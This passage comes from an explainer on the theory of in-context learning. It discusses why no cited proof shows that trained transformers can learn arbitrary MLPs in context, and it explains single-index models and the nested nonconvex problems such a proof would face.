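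None of these five papers proves that training produces a transformer that can learn an MLP with arbitrary hidden weights from examples and predict its output at new inputs. Li and colleagues mention earlier proofs for some other nonlinear functions, including low-degree polynomials and single-index models. A single-index model, g(w · x), depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. The XOR network from the earlier sections is a single-index model, since both of its hidden units use x₁ + x₂. The random networks in the experiments by Garg and colleagues are not single-index models, because each of their 100 hidden units uses a different weighted sum.

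A proof that training leads to in-context gradient descent on an MLP would have to deal with two nested nonconvex problems. Training would have to find transformer weights that carry out gradient descent on the emulated MLP, and that gradient descent would have to find good hidden weights for each prompt. The inner problem is convex in linear and logistic regression, and it doesn't arise in Li and colleagues' model, which only looks up labels.
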